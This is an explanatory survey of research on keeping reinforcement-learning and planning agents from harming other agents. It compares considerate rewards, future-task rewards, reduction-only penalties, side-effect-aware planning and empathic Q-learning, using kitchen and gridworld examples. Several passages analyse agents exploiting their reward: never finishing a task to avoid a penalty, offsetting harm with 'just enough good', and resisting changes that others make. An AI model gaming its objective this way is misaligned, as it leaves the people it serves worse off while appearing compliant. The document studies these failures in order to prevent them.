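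Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, also measure effects over the whole run, without knowing anyone's rewards. They study an AI assistant that helps one user while a bystander shares the space. Their measure is empowerment, the amount of information that a person's actions carry about the state a few steps later. It is high if different actions lead to different futures and zero if the person's actions make no difference. They add up the bystander's discounted empowerment over every step and compare the sum with the sum under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

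When assistants were trained only to help the user, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated gridworlds, depending on the condition. Borrowing the hammer would probably lower the waiting worker's empowerment too, because the worker can change less about the workshop while the hammer is gone. However, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues caution that empowerment may depend on features of the environment that nobody wants to control. A value function leaves out such features if the designer has the right one.

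### The future-task reward as a special case

The considerate reward grew out of the future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues, and without discounting it contains that reward as a special case. In its basic form, that reward adds β·D(s′)·Σ p(i)·Vᵢ(s′) to r₁ on every step, where D is 1 at a terminal state and 1 − γ before it. (The probability of future task i is written p(i) here, because F now has another meaning.)

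The derivation takes four steps:

1. Set γ = 1 in the future-task reward. The factor 1 − γ is now zero, so the agent receives only r₁ until it reaches a terminal state.
2. Set γ = 1 in the considerate reward and choose the average form of F. The final step then pays α₁·r₁ + α₂·Σ P(V)·V(s′).
3. Set α₁ = 1 and α₂ = β, so that the weights agree.
4. Let the set of value functions contain only the acting agent's own functions Vᵢ for its possible future tasks, and give each the probability p(i). If several tasks have the same value function, add their probabilities.

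The two rewards are now equal on every step. If the environment is deterministic, the same substitutions show that the form of F that penalizes only reductions matches the future-task reward with the initial state as its reference.

The derivation also shows what the considerate reward adds to the earlier method. The value functions can belong to other agents, and Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues point out in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* that they can also come from other kinds of reward. In the earlier method, a future task gives a reward only when it is completed.

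The result depends on Krakovna and colleagues' assumption that γ is strictly below 1, which makes their task values shrink with the distance to the goal. With γ = 1, every goal that the agent is certain to reach has a value of 1, whether it is two steps away or two thousand. In *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020) prove that, for tasks with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the optimal policy without discounting maximizes the probability of ever reaching the goal. So the special case would penalize the agent for leaving a box permanently stuck, but not for making it take longer to fetch. A designer could restore the distinction by computing each Vᵢ with its own discount factor, since the considerate reward can use any function of the state.

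When γ is below 1, the two rewards differ in timing. Suppose again that the agent waits k steps in a place where the average value is v and then finishes there. The future-task reward adds βv in total, whatever k is. The considerate reward adds nothing during the wait and γᵏ⁺¹α₂v at the end, which shrinks towards zero as the wait grows. This gives the considerate agent a reason to finish sooner if v is positive and later if v is negative. Krakovna and colleagues' agent never faces a negative v, because their task values lie between 0 and 1, but a considerate agent does whenever the other agents receive a negative reward at each step.

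### The incentive never to finish

Suppose γ = 0.99, the acting agent receives a reward of −1 per step, and both coefficients equal 1. The others' value is −150 wherever the agent stops. If the agent never finishes, its discounted return is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. If it finishes after ten steps, its step rewards add up to −(1 − 0.99¹⁰)/0.01 ≈ −9.6 and the final term adds 0.99¹⁰ × (−150) ≈ −135.7, for a total of about −145.

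| The agent finishes after | Cost of its own steps | Cost from the others' value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 9.6 | 135.7 | 145.2 |
| 100 steps | 63.4 | 54.9 | 118.3 |
| 300 steps | 95.1 | 7.4 | 102.5 |
| Never | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Each delay makes the total smaller, so the best policy is to carry on forever.

This incentive is perverse for two reasons. First, it can arise even if the robot has harmed no one. A value of −150 may be the best the students could ever have had, since cooking takes time even in a perfect kitchen. Second, the students in the two-stage model can start only when the robot has finished, so never finishing is the worst thing the robot can do to them, yet its reward contains no term for this harm.

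In this example, never finishing is better whenever the others' value is below −1/(1 − γ) = −100. A single student who also gets a penalty of 1 per step and discounts at the same rate can't have a value that low. The problem appears if F adds up the penalties of several people, if their penalty per step is larger than the robot's, or if α₂ is large.

We can explain the incentive by treating 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends on any given step. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) notes that this interpretation fits every discounted problem. On each step the robot waits, there is then a 1% chance that everything stops before the 150 is counted. The considerate reward applies no penalty when that happens. The future-task reward does include a term for this case, which is why it has the factor 1 − γ before the end.

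Applying that rule to the others' value would remove the incentive here. The robot would receive a penalty of (1 − γ) × 150 = 1.5 on each step before the end and 150 at the end. The others' part of the penalty would then be 150 however long the robot took. The total would be about 160 after ten steps and 250 if it never finished. But the robot would also receive a penalty for temporary states, such as a fridge that is open while it takes out the lettuce.

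Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead prove that the incentive can't arise under certain conditions. They call a policy terminating if, from any state, it eventually reaches a terminal state with probability 1. Their Proposition 1 has three conditions:

- There is no discounting (γ = 1).
- The acting agent's own reward r₁ is negative on every step before it terminates.
- At least one terminating policy exists.

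If the agent then receives the considerate reward with the average form of F, every optimal policy terminates with probability 1.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal policy has some chance of never finishing from a certain state. The environment has finitely many states and actions, so every step incurs at least some fixed positive penalty. A run that never ends therefore has an infinite total penalty, and any positive chance of such a run makes the expected return −∞. A terminating policy has a finite expected number of steps and incurs the final term once, so its expected return is finite. It therefore does better than the supposedly optimal policy, which is a contradiction. In the example, the total penalty would be 10 + 150 = 160 for finishing after ten steps, 1 more for each further step, and infinite for never finishing.

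The argument follows a theorem by Illanes and colleagues about agents that incur a cost at every step until they reach a goal. Both the argument and the theorem belong to the older theory of stochastic shortest paths, where a terminating policy is called "proper". *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) also uses the fact that if all costs are positive, every improper policy has an infinite cost from some state.

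The proof also relies on two conditions that the proposition doesn't list. First, α₁ must be positive. The reward formula allows α₁ = 0, but then the agent loses nothing by taking more steps, so it can avoid the 150 by never stopping. Second, the others' values must be finite. An undiscounted student who loses 1 per step and can never reach her goal has a value of −∞, so the designer has to cap her loss, as with the 50 steps after which she gives up. With finite values, the same proof works for the worst-case form.

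The condition on discounting is the most restrictive in practice, since many reinforcement learning systems discount. Even with γ = 1, a time limit can cause the same problem. Illanes and colleagues warn that an agent with only negative rewards and a finite horizon may prefer a small penalty at each step until time runs out to a large one for reaching its goal. If training cuts off each run after 100 steps and applies no penalty for the effect on other agents at that point, the robot is penalized 100 for waiting until the cutoff and 160 for finishing after ten steps. The preprint's experiments all use γ = 1 and negative step rewards, so they don't test how a considerate agent behaves with discounting.

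## The case for penalizing only the reductions

The average form of F gives a robot a reason to improve other people's prospects, even if its designer only wanted it to make a salad. A more limited view is that an agent doing a task should not leave others worse off, but has no mandate to improve their lives. Most people expect a flatmate to put the frying pan back but not to reorganize the cupboards, and some would be annoyed if he did.

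Krakovna and colleagues start from a similar position in their 2020 paper. They assume that an agent should depart from a default course of action, such as doing nothing, only to complete its task. They present their method as a way to capture the heuristic "do no harm". Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues apply the same idea to the returns of other agents.

Another practical argument for the limited view is that the designer may be wrong about what people want. In an earlier workshop paper, Alamdari and colleagues warn that an agent with an unsuitable set of value functions might cause more negative side effects in a misguided effort to help. Suppose the designer wrongly believes that the students would cook faster with the spices in alphabetical order. The average form gives the robot a reason to rearrange a shelf that everyone knew by heart. If the robot gets no reward for gains, it has no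 reason to touch the shelf. A mistake about what people want can still lead it to overlook a harm, but won't lead it to make unwanted changes in order to help.

### Ignoring the gains

The reduction-only form compares the final state s′ with the initial state s₀:

F(s′) = Σ P(V)·min(V(s′), V(s₀))

For each value function V, the formula takes the lower of the value at the end and the value at the start. If the robot has made things worse under V, the lower value is V(s′), so F falls by the loss times P(V). If the robot has made things better, the lower value is V(s₀), the same as if nothing had changed. As with the future-task reward, the minimum equals V(s₀) minus the loss, so the agent can raise F only by reducing the losses. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues chose the initial state as the reference because it is one of the simplest options, although it can give an agent a reason to resist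 changes that other people make. A later method, in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), calculates a side-effect penalty from values that the agent learns for random, imagined rewards.

An example with two students shows how the three forms of F differ. Students A and B are equally likely to use the kitchen next, and each needs 12 steps to make a meal if the robot changes nothing. The robot can finish in one of three states. In X, it has moved the knives and chopping boards to A's end of the kitchen, so A needs 4 steps and B needs 16. In Y, it has changed nothing. In Z, it has pushed a chair out of the way, saving each student one step.

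| Final state | Student A | Student B | Average | Worst case | Reductions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −4 | −16 | −10 | −16 | −14 |
| Y | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| Z | −11 | −11 | −11 | −11 | −12 |

If all three states take the robot equally long to reach, it chooses X under the average form and Z under the worst-case form. The reduction-only form gives Y and Z the same score, so the robot chooses whichever takes less effort, which means leaving the chair alone. With α₁ = 1, α₂ = 10 and no discounting, a robot with the worst-case form would take up to ten extra steps to push the chair, while a robot with the reduction-only form would take none.

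In X, A gains eight steps and B loses four. In the average form, A's gain offsets B's loss. The reduction-only form ignores the gain and subtracts half of B's loss, because B has a probability of one half. In general, F reaches its maximum only if no value function with a positive probability is lower at the end than at the start. Economists call such a change, which leaves nobody worse off, a weak Pareto improvement.

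This protection depends on taking the minimum for each student before averaging. If the formula first averaged the two students and then compared the result with the start, X would count as a rise from −12 to −10, and B's loss would not be penalized. The same thing happens if a single V represents the students' combined return, which rises from −24 to −20. The considerate reward allows such a V, so a designer who wants to protect each student needs a separate V for each.

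Even with separate value functions, the formula lets the robot cause harm if its own gain is large enough. The loss in X lowers F by 2, so with α₁ = 1 the robot will still choose X over Y if X saves it more than 2α₂ steps. A designer who thinks the robot should never make B worse off for its own convenience would need a hard constraint or a very large α₂.

### Harm and repair to the same person

Gains and losses can still cancel within one value function. Suppose the robot breaks B's good pan, which adds four steps to her task, and then lays out her ingredients, which saves her four. Her value is −12 again, so the robot receives no penalty. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 preprint that the best policy might involve causing negative side effects and doing "just enough good" to make up for them.

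Some of this cancelling is desirable. A robot that opens the fridge and then shuts it has also undone its own harm, and a penalty that still counted the open door would remove the robot's reason to shut it. But V measures only how well B can do in the end. She might think that having her ingredients laid out doesn't make up for a broken pan, and unless her reward function reflects this, the robot will treat one as offsetting the other.

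The formula can also be too cautious when several value functions are guesses about one person. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a student wants soup and a 10% chance that she wants salad. Moving the pots would change her value from −12 to −4 if she wants soup, or to −16 if she wants salad. Her expected value would rise from −12 to −5.2, and she would probably be glad of the change. But under the reduction-only form, the move scores 0.9 × (−12) + 0.1 × (−16) = −12.4, slightly worse than the −12 for doing nothing.

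The designer can avoid this by averaging the guesses about each student before taking the minimum. The robot may then gamble on a student's behalf if the gamble is good for her on average, but it still can't offset her losses with another student's gains. Whether to allow such gambles is as much about consent as arithmetic. The published formula is the stricter version, and the paper doesn't discuss the choice.

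Replacing the minimum with a loss that omits V(s₀) also reduces the incentive never to finish. In the earlier example, the agent's discount factor was 0.99, it lost 1 per step, and the others' value was −150 wherever it stopped. The reduction-only form keeps this incentive, because V(s₀) is also −150 and the agent receives it only when it finishes. If the designer keeps only the loss, an agent that harms nobody receives 0 at the end. Its return is then −9.6 if it finishes after ten steps and −100 if it carries on forever. Without discounting, dropping V(s₀) does not affect the choice among policies that finish. An agent that cannot avoid causing a large loss may still get a higher return by delaying it.

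### Six agents and a doll

The doll experiment described earlier also tested the reduction-only form and a self-regarding reward. Agent 1 learns where to leave a doll that six agents use in turn, and the experimenters assign the same probability to the value function of each agent's best policy.

| Extra reward | What agent 1 does with the doll |
|---|---|
| None | Takes it away |
| Self-regarding | Leaves it at its own door |
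| Average | Leaves it as close as possible to most of the agents |
| Worst case | Leaves it where the distance to the furthest agent is smallest |
| Reductions only | Leaves it where it was |

With the reduction-only form, the doll stays where it is because moving it would make agent 6 worse off. The other agents might save more steps than agent 6 would lose, but their savings don't reduce the penalty.

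The self-regarding agent behaves as if it might come back to play with the doll again, so it leaves the doll where that would be most convenient. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues based this agent on the future-task reward, but without the reference state that Krakovna and colleagues added to it. Unlike the reduction-only agent, the self-regarding agent therefore considers only its own returns and also receives a reward for improving them. If the experimenters had ignored gains here too, agent 1 would have had no reason to carry the doll to its own door, so this row of the table doesn't show that every self-regarding method would move the doll.

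The workshop paper reports the same five outcomes with α₂ = 5 instead of 10, so they don't depend on one exact weight. The experiment is small, with 200,000 training steps for each extra reward and about 30 seconds of computing time in total. The paper presents it as an illustration of how the formulas differ. It uses only one layout, so we can't infer how often they would differ elsewhere.

The doll example also illustrates the main objection to penalizing only reductions, which is that the penalty protects whatever arrangement the agent happens to find. Agent 6 keeps its advantage only because of where the doll was at the start. The previous section's example of the three students and the frying pan illustrates the same problem with numbers.

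- If the pan starts by the stove, moving it to the shelf costs students A and B four steps each, an average loss of about 2.7.
- If the pan starts on the shelf, moving it to the stove costs student C seven steps, an average loss of about 2.3.

Under the reduction-only form, the robot leaves the pan alone in both cases. This form treats the starting arrangement as something people are entitled to, while the other two ignore where the pan started.

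One defence is Amodei and colleagues' argument that the present state of an environment may already reflect what people want. This is plausible if a kitchen's users have settled on a place for the pan, but much weaker if somebody dropped it there by accident or one student has been hogging it. Even then, it's debatable whether a robot that came to make a salad should decide who gets the pan.

### Lost goals in symbolic planning

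The reduction-only idea doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, apply it to symbolic planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that makes certain facts true. A state is the set of facts that are true at that moment, such as "the door is open". Each action has conditions that must hold before an agent can take it, and a list of facts that it adds or removes. There are no returns here, so the authors ask whether another agent can still reach its goal. They define three kinds of side effect:

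- A fluent side effect is a change to any fact that the goal did not ask the agent to change. ("Fluent" is the planning term for a fact that can change.)
- A goal side effect occurs if another agent could have reached a certain goal from the initial state but cannot reach it after the plan.
- A policy side effect occurs if another agent's existing way of reaching a goal would have worked from the initial state but no longer works, even if the agent could find another way.

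Any plan that makes a goal unreachable also breaks every policy for reaching it, but a plan can break some of those policies and leave the goal reachable by another. Penalizing broken policies, even when the goal is still reachable, can spare other agents the effort of planning again.

The paper's main example is a robot truck that drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. Animals cannot enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, all three goals are out of reach. But the truck can clean up to three squares, and with a better plan it leaves the beaver a path to the tree and the raccoon a path to the fountain, though not the path the raccoon had planned to take. That plan puts one goal, the wood, out of reach and breaks two policies.

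Klassen and colleagues score a plan by listing pairs of agents and goals, giving each pair a weight, and adding up the weights of the pairs whose goal is now out of reach. The list contains only goals that the agents could reach at the start, so the truck gets no credit for making new ones reachable. This is the reduction-only formula with V equal to 1 when an agent can reach its goal and 0 when it cannot. V(s₀) is then 1 for every pair on the list, and the loss for a pair is 1 exactly when the plan has put its goal out of reach. If the weights are probabilities, the score is the probability that the next agent can no longer reach its goal.

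An ordinary planner can find the cheapest plan for a problem but has no concept of harm to others. The paper therefore rewrites the problem so that the cheapest solution is also the plan with the lowest score. For goal side effects, the rewritten problem has the following stages:

1. The acting agent reaches its own goal. Its actions are free.
2. A special action saves a copy of every fact.
3. For each pair on the list, the planner restores the saved state, makes only that agent's actions available, and may act out a way for it to reach its goal.
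4. If the agent reaches the goal, the planner ticks off the pair for free. Otherwise it must pay the weight of the pair to tick it off.
5. The problem is solved when the planner has ticked off every pair.

For policy side effects, the planner works backwards through another agent's plan instead of acting out that agent's turns. It finds which facts must hold for the last step to succeed, then for the last two steps, and so on. If any of these sets of facts holds when the acting agent has finished, the other agent can continue its plan from the matching step. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that the optimal solutions to the rewritten problems correspond exactly to the plans with the fewest side effects, or the lowest weighted score.

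Because the planning method doesn't penalize the acting agent for the number of actions it takes, the agent will take a detour of any length to save a single goal of another agent. But it must always reach its own goal, however this affects the others. The caring coefficients, by contrast, allow a compromise in both cases.

Klassen and colleagues tested the method on the truck problem and on adapted versions of three standard planning domains, in which the agents are aircraft, floor-painting robots or warehouse hoists. The table adds up their results for ten distinct problems, with a total of 52 policies and 27 agent-goal pairs.

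| Type of plan | Facts changed | Policies broken | Goals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Fewest changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Fewest broken policies | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| Fewest lost goals | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Changing fewer facts helped the other agents only a little. In one floor-painting problem, the plan that changed the fewest facts made another robot's goal unreachable, while the ordinary plan did not. This supports the authors' claim that the amount of change is a poor measure of harm to others. There is less evidence on lost goals than on broken policies, because ordinary plans made other agents' goals unreachable in only three of the ten problems. The authors chose domains in which agents can get in each other's way, and they caution that the number of side effects depends heavily on such details.

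The extra care also takes time. Ordinary planning took about half a second per problem, while planning on the rewritten versions took 5 to 97 seconds, plus up to 18 seconds for the rewriting. When the experimenters added two irrelevant copies of every object to one warehouse problem, the rewriting time rose from about 1 second to about 50.

A planner, like the robot whose states leave out the fridge door, cannot protect anything missing from its description of the world. People usually write these descriptions by hand for a specific job and leave out whatever the job doesn't involve, which may be why planning researchers have paid little attention to side effects. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* argues that incomplete objectives may become an important issue for future planning systems and proposes the problem as a challenge to the field.

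The yes-or-no measure also misses some losses that a value function would register. If the truck's oil makes the beaver walk ten times as far to the tree, the beaver can still get there, so the measure records no loss. Klassen and colleagues suggest a variant that accounts for the quality of the remaining options, but they don't test it.

They also call their method somewhat myopic, because it considers only what each agent could do immediately after the plan. The planner restores the same saved state for every pair, so it never checks whether several agents could reach their goals one after another. Suppose a kitchen has two eggs and two students who each want one for breakfast. If the robot uses one egg, either student could still have the remaining one, so the plan counts as having no goal side effects, even though only one student can have an egg.

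## When the agent's own abilities are a poor guide to those of others

Protecting only the robot's own abilities works well if whatever makes the kitchen worse for the students also makes it worse for the robot. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of the shared kitchen.

### The kitchen experiment

The agents collect ingredients from the fridge or the shelves, and every action has a reward of −1. The experimenters first trained the next agent on its task, which fixed its policy and gave them its value function. They then trained the acting agent under three rewards:

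- The unmodified reward covers only the acting agent's own task.
- The own-ability baseline adds the average form of F, but with the value function the acting agent would have if it did the next agent's task itself.
- The considerate reward adds the same form of F with the next agent's value function.

Both caring coefficients were 1 and there was no discounting, so the considerate reward counted the next agent's steps the same as the acting agent's. The two modified rewards differed only in whose body and needs the value function described.

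An agent's "step difference" is the number of steps it took minus the number it would have needed from the initial state if it had ignored everyone else. Each cell of the table lists the acting agent's step difference first and the next agent's second. The symbol ∞ means that the agent could not complete its task.

| Reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
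| Own-ability baseline | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Considerate | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the Salad example, both modified rewards make the robot take one extra step to close the fridge door, because an open fridge would spoil the food and stop the robot as well as the student from cooking.

In Peanut, the robot's cooking contaminates the kitchen. One step of cleaning is enough for most cooks, including the robot, but the next agent has an allergy and can cook only if the robot disinfects the kitchen, which takes two steps. With the own-ability baseline, the robot only cleans before leaving, so the next agent still can't cook.

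In Salt, the next agent can't finish its task unless the robot puts the salt shaker back on the shelves. Both modified rewards make the robot do so, which takes one extra step. But the robot is tall and the next agent is short. With the own-ability baseline, the robot may choose the top shelf, and the next agent then needs one more step to get the salt.

In Cookies, the next agent wants to bake. The robot doesn't need the oven for its own meal, but under either modified reward it spends one step turning the oven on, which saves the next agent two. (Whether anyone wanted the oven on is another matter.)

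### When the two rewards agree

To see why the two rewards differ in Peanut, suppose that making a meal takes 10 steps in a suitable kitchen and that an agent who can't cook gives up after 50.

| What the robot does | Extra steps now | Robot's steps for the next meal | Allergic student's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Cleans | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Disinfects | 2 | 10 | 10 |

With the own-ability baseline, the totals for doing nothing, cleaning alone and disinfecting are 50, 11 and 12, so the robot cleans. With the considerate reward, they are 50, 51 and 12, so it disinfects. Cleaning alone is then worse than doing nothing, because it takes a step and helps nobody.

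The same comparison works for any two end states. Suppose the robot can finish in x or in y, and y takes k more steps. Let U be the extra term, which may be based on the robot's own values or on other people's. Without discounting, the robot chooses y if

α₂ · (U(y) − U(x)) > α₁ · k

Two terms therefore lead to the same choice if U(y) − U(x) is above α₁k/α₂ for both, or below it for both. If this holds for every pair of end states the robot can reach, training with either term produces the same behavior, apart from ties.

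The terms don't have to be equal. In Salad, an open fridge might lower the student's return far more than the robot's, but the robot would shut the door either way because both losses exceed the one step it takes to do so. In Cookies, a warm oven saves either cook two steps, again more than the one step it takes to turn it on.

The size of the benefit also matters, not just the ranking of the end states. Suppose that moving a heavy pot to a low shelf takes the robot three steps, but would save the robot one step next time and a student on crutches six. The robot and the student would both prefer the pot on the low shelf, but with coefficients of 1, only the considerate robot moves it, because it counts the student's six steps instead of its own one. The designer could fix this by raising α₂ above 3, since the robot's own one-step benefit, multiplied by α₂, would then exceed the three steps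 of effort.

Raising the weight α₂ can't fix the problem in Peanut, because the robot cooks equally well in a clean kitchen and a disinfected one, so the difference in its own term is zero at any α₂. If the robot's preference is the reverse of the student's, a higher weight makes things worse.

### Bodies, needs, access and knowledge

The robot and the other agents differ in their bodies in the Salt example and in their needs in the Peanut example. These differences can also make a self-regarding robot do unnecessary work. For example, a short robot with tall flatmates would take extra steps to put the salt on a low shelf, although nobody else needs it there.

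A difference in access rights has the same effect. If the options form in the mail room example counted only the acting agent's own ability to collect another package, it would give all three places for the key the same score. The agent would then leave the key in Room 1, the closest, and shut out three of the five others. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues trained the agent with the others' options instead. The score then differed between the rooms, so the weight α₂ affected where the agent left the key. It chose Room 1 when α₂ was 1, Room 2 when it was 5, and the Common Area when it was 25.

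*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) points out that an agent can harm people by changing what they know or believe. For example, a household robot that rearranges the kitchen cupboards may leave a person not knowing where the plates are. The robot knows where it put them and can fetch them as quickly as before, so its own abilities haven't suffered.

Using the student's value function solves this only if the function describes how she really behaves. If the designer computes V as though she could see through cupboard doors, the new arrangement doesn't lower it. V has to be computed for a policy in which she opens the old cupboard first, and the state has to record what she believes as well as where the plates are. Klassen and his co-authors extended an existing method for avoiding physical side effects so that, in certain cases, it also avoids some side effects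 on beliefs.

When the agent and the person are alike in the relevant way, the agent's own values can be a very good guide. In a gridworld by Tong and colleagues, a person is stuck in a large vat, and the agent can smash the vat to free them. The agent's task reward is 1 for reaching a goal and −0.01 for each step, with no reward for rescuing the person. To judge how the person is doing, the agent takes their perspective and applies values it learned from its own experience. If the agent enters a vat during training, it too is stuck until the episode ends, so it learns how little reward it can get from inside one.

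Near the end of training, this agent freed the person in at least 99.5% of episodes in all four layouts that had someone in a vat. An agent with only the task reward did so in fewer than 4% of episodes in three of the layouts. In the fourth, it smashed the vat because the vat stood on its shortest route. Tong and colleagues regard the shared danger as a very important feature of the environment because it gives the agent a basis for empathy. An agent that could climb out of a vat would have no experience of that danger, much as the robot in Peanut has no experience of allergies.

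### Replies from the self-regarding side

The own-ability baseline simplifies the future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues, so a defender of that method could object that it wasn't a fair test. The baseline had no discounting and no reference state, and its only future task was the one the next agent was about to do.

Adding only the reference state would change one column of the table. In Cookies, the robot would no longer get a reward for making the next task easier, so it would leave the oven off. In Peanut, it would still stop after cleaning, because a clean kitchen already restores its own value to the initial level. In Salt, it would still have no reason to avoid the top shelf. The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that the usual reference states ignore human preferences and may lead to a penalty for every side effect.

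Penalizing every side effect could, however, help in Peanut. Suppose the kitchen had no traces of peanut at the start, and the future tasks include every goal state. Some of those goals require a kitchen without traces. A robot that has only cleaned would have to disinfect before reaching them, so they are slightly further away than they would have been from the reference state. Goals that allow traces can't offset this loss, because the method ignores gains. The robot therefore has a reason to disinfect, even though nobody has told it about allergies.

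The robot has only a weak reason to disinfect. If disinfecting takes two steps and γ is 0.99, the delay lowers the value of each goal that needs a kitchen without traces by at most 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02. If the robot receives a reward of −1 per step, the weight β would have to be about 100 before it disinfected, even if every future task needed such a kitchen. Krakovna and colleagues tried weights from 0.3 to 1,000, so a weight of 100 isn't out of the question, although their tasks had no negative reward per step. But with that weight, the robot would have just as much reason to undo any other change that took as long to reverse and affected as many goals, whether or not anybody minded the change.

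Krakovna and colleagues suggest that later work could learn the probabilities of future tasks from human feedback. The robot could then give more weight to goals that people care about. But it would still measure how quickly it could reach those goals itself, so a kitchen it could disinfect in two steps would look almost as good as one it had already disinfected.

The experiment also didn't include relative reachability or attainable utility preservation. We can only roughly predict how they would behave, and the prediction depends on the reference state.

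Relative reachability would probably do better than the baseline in Salt if it used the initial state as the reference. Under the considerate reward, the next agent needed no more steps than it would have from the initial state, so the salt must have started somewhere convenient for a short person. Leaving the salt on the top shelf makes states with it in its old place slightly harder to reach, which gives the robot a reason to put it back.

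But if the reference is the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its current action, relative reachability could fail even in Salad, for the same reason as in the front door and vase example. Attainable utility preservation uses this reference state and has the same problem. Neither method would reward the robot for preheating the oven in Cookies.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that the deviation measure d in the general formula r − β·d could also take other agents into account. A supporter of reference states could therefore accept the result in Peanut and define d to account for the student's abilities.

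Another reply is that the considerate reward contained more information. Both modified rewards reflected the next agent's task, but only the considerate reward reflected that agent's allergy and height. The experimenters supplied the correct value function, and the acting agent had no uncertainty about it. It's not surprising that a robot does better with this information. A designer who knew that an allergic student was coming could also have made disinfecting the kitchen part of the task.

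The considerate reward doesn't require certainty about others' abilities, though. In the example with the 10-step meal, disinfecting takes one more step than cleaning and saves an allergic student 40 steps. If p is the probability that the next student has an allergy, the robot should disinfect when 40p is greater than 1, or p is above 2.5%. A designer who knows only that a few students in a hundred have allergies would still get the right behavior. But if the designer never thought of allergies, p would be set to zero, and the robot would clean and leave, as it does with the own-ability baseline.

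One could try to fix the self-regarding approach by computing the robot's value function as if the robot had an allergy. This would work in Peanut, but the designer would then be modeling a student instead of the robot.

### How much of the result survives

The result in Peanut is the strongest of the four. It holds for any reward based only on how well the robot itself could do the next agent's task, because the robot loses nothing by leaving the kitchen clean but not disinfected. This follows from the formula, so a larger experiment wouldn't overturn it. A self-regarding method with a wide range of goals and a suitable reference state might still lead the robot to disinfect the kitchen, as part of a general tendency to put everything back.

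The salt example is weaker evidence. Using either shelf takes the robot one extra step, and if both are equally convenient for its own future use, the choice is a tie. Whether the next agent needs an extra step would then depend on how the learning algorithm breaks the tie. A small preference for leaving things where they were would be enough to prevent that extra step.

Salad and Cookies support the self-regarding approach on the narrower question of whether the robot's abilities can stand in for the student's, because the robot behaved the same way whether the designer used its own value function or the next agent's. Spoiled food, a broken oven or a blocked door affects almost any cook, so a designer may not need to describe each student to prevent such damage.

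The designer can also combine approaches in the same kitchen. The set of value functions in the considerate reward can include the robot's own, as it does in the special case of the future-task reward. A designer could use the robot's value functions for a broad range of tasks to cover damage that affects everyone, and add separate value functions for people whose needs the robot doesn't share, such as the student with the allergy.

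## How the values of other agents are estimated

The considerate reward takes the value functions and their probabilities as given, so a designer who wants to protect a student with an allergy must already have a value function that describes that student. In the 2021 preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address how to acquire a realistic distribution over value functions. They assume that a designer could get one by watching the environment, running simulations or crowdsourcing. In the 2024 follow-up, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also take the distribution as given. They suggest that voting could combine the value functions of a group's members, but the designer would still need to know each member's value function.

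### Training the other agents first

In most of their experiments, including the kitchen experiment, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues avoid the problem by training the other agents first. Q-learning gives each of these agents a table of Q-values, and V for a state is the highest Q-value in that state. In one test, in which two agents each make a box, the other agent trained for 400,000 steps before the acting agent trained for 700,000.

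The values are accurate because the agent that trained in advance is the one that later uses the environment. To get accurate values for a real kitchen, the designer would have to know the student's goals and physical abilities, and would need a simulator good enough to train a stand-in for her. The student would also have to behave like the stand-in. Q-learning estimates the values of the best policy, so V is too high for a student who forgets where things are and walks back and forth.

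The stand-in's training must also cover the states in which the robot might leave the kitchen. Suppose the table of Q-values starts at zero and every step has a reward of −1. If the fridge was always shut during training, states with an open fridge still have a value of 0, while a kitchen in which the student needs eight steps to make a meal has a value of −8. The robot would then get a higher reward for leaving the fridge open. The designer can prevent this by starting some training runs in damaged kitchens, but only for the kinds of damage they anticipate.

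### Swapping positions

A robot can also estimate another agent's value from what it has learned about its own rewards. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, take their inspiration from the golden rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like others to treat them. Deep Q-learning estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of a table. Their agent has two such networks. The first, Q, estimates the agent's own return in the usual way. The second, Q_emp, also takes the other agent into account, and the acting agent chooses the action with the highest Q_emp. Each update has four steps:

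1. The agent receives a reward r and arrives in state s′.
2. The program constructs a state s″ in which the two agents have swapped positions.
3. It calculates own = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) and other = γ·max Q(s″, a′), where each maximum is over the possible next actions a′.
4. It adjusts Q towards own, and Q_emp towards w·own + (1 − w)·other.

The number w is the agent's "selfishness". At w = 1, the method is ordinary deep Q-learning.

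In the first of two gridworld tests, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. The robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it keeps operating, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, the one that was above or to the right harms the other. If the cat harms the robot, the run ends, and if the robot harms the cat, the cat leaves the room.

The more selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which removed the only danger in the room. The less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat. They received no penalty for harming it and relied only on their own experience of how harmful a collision is.

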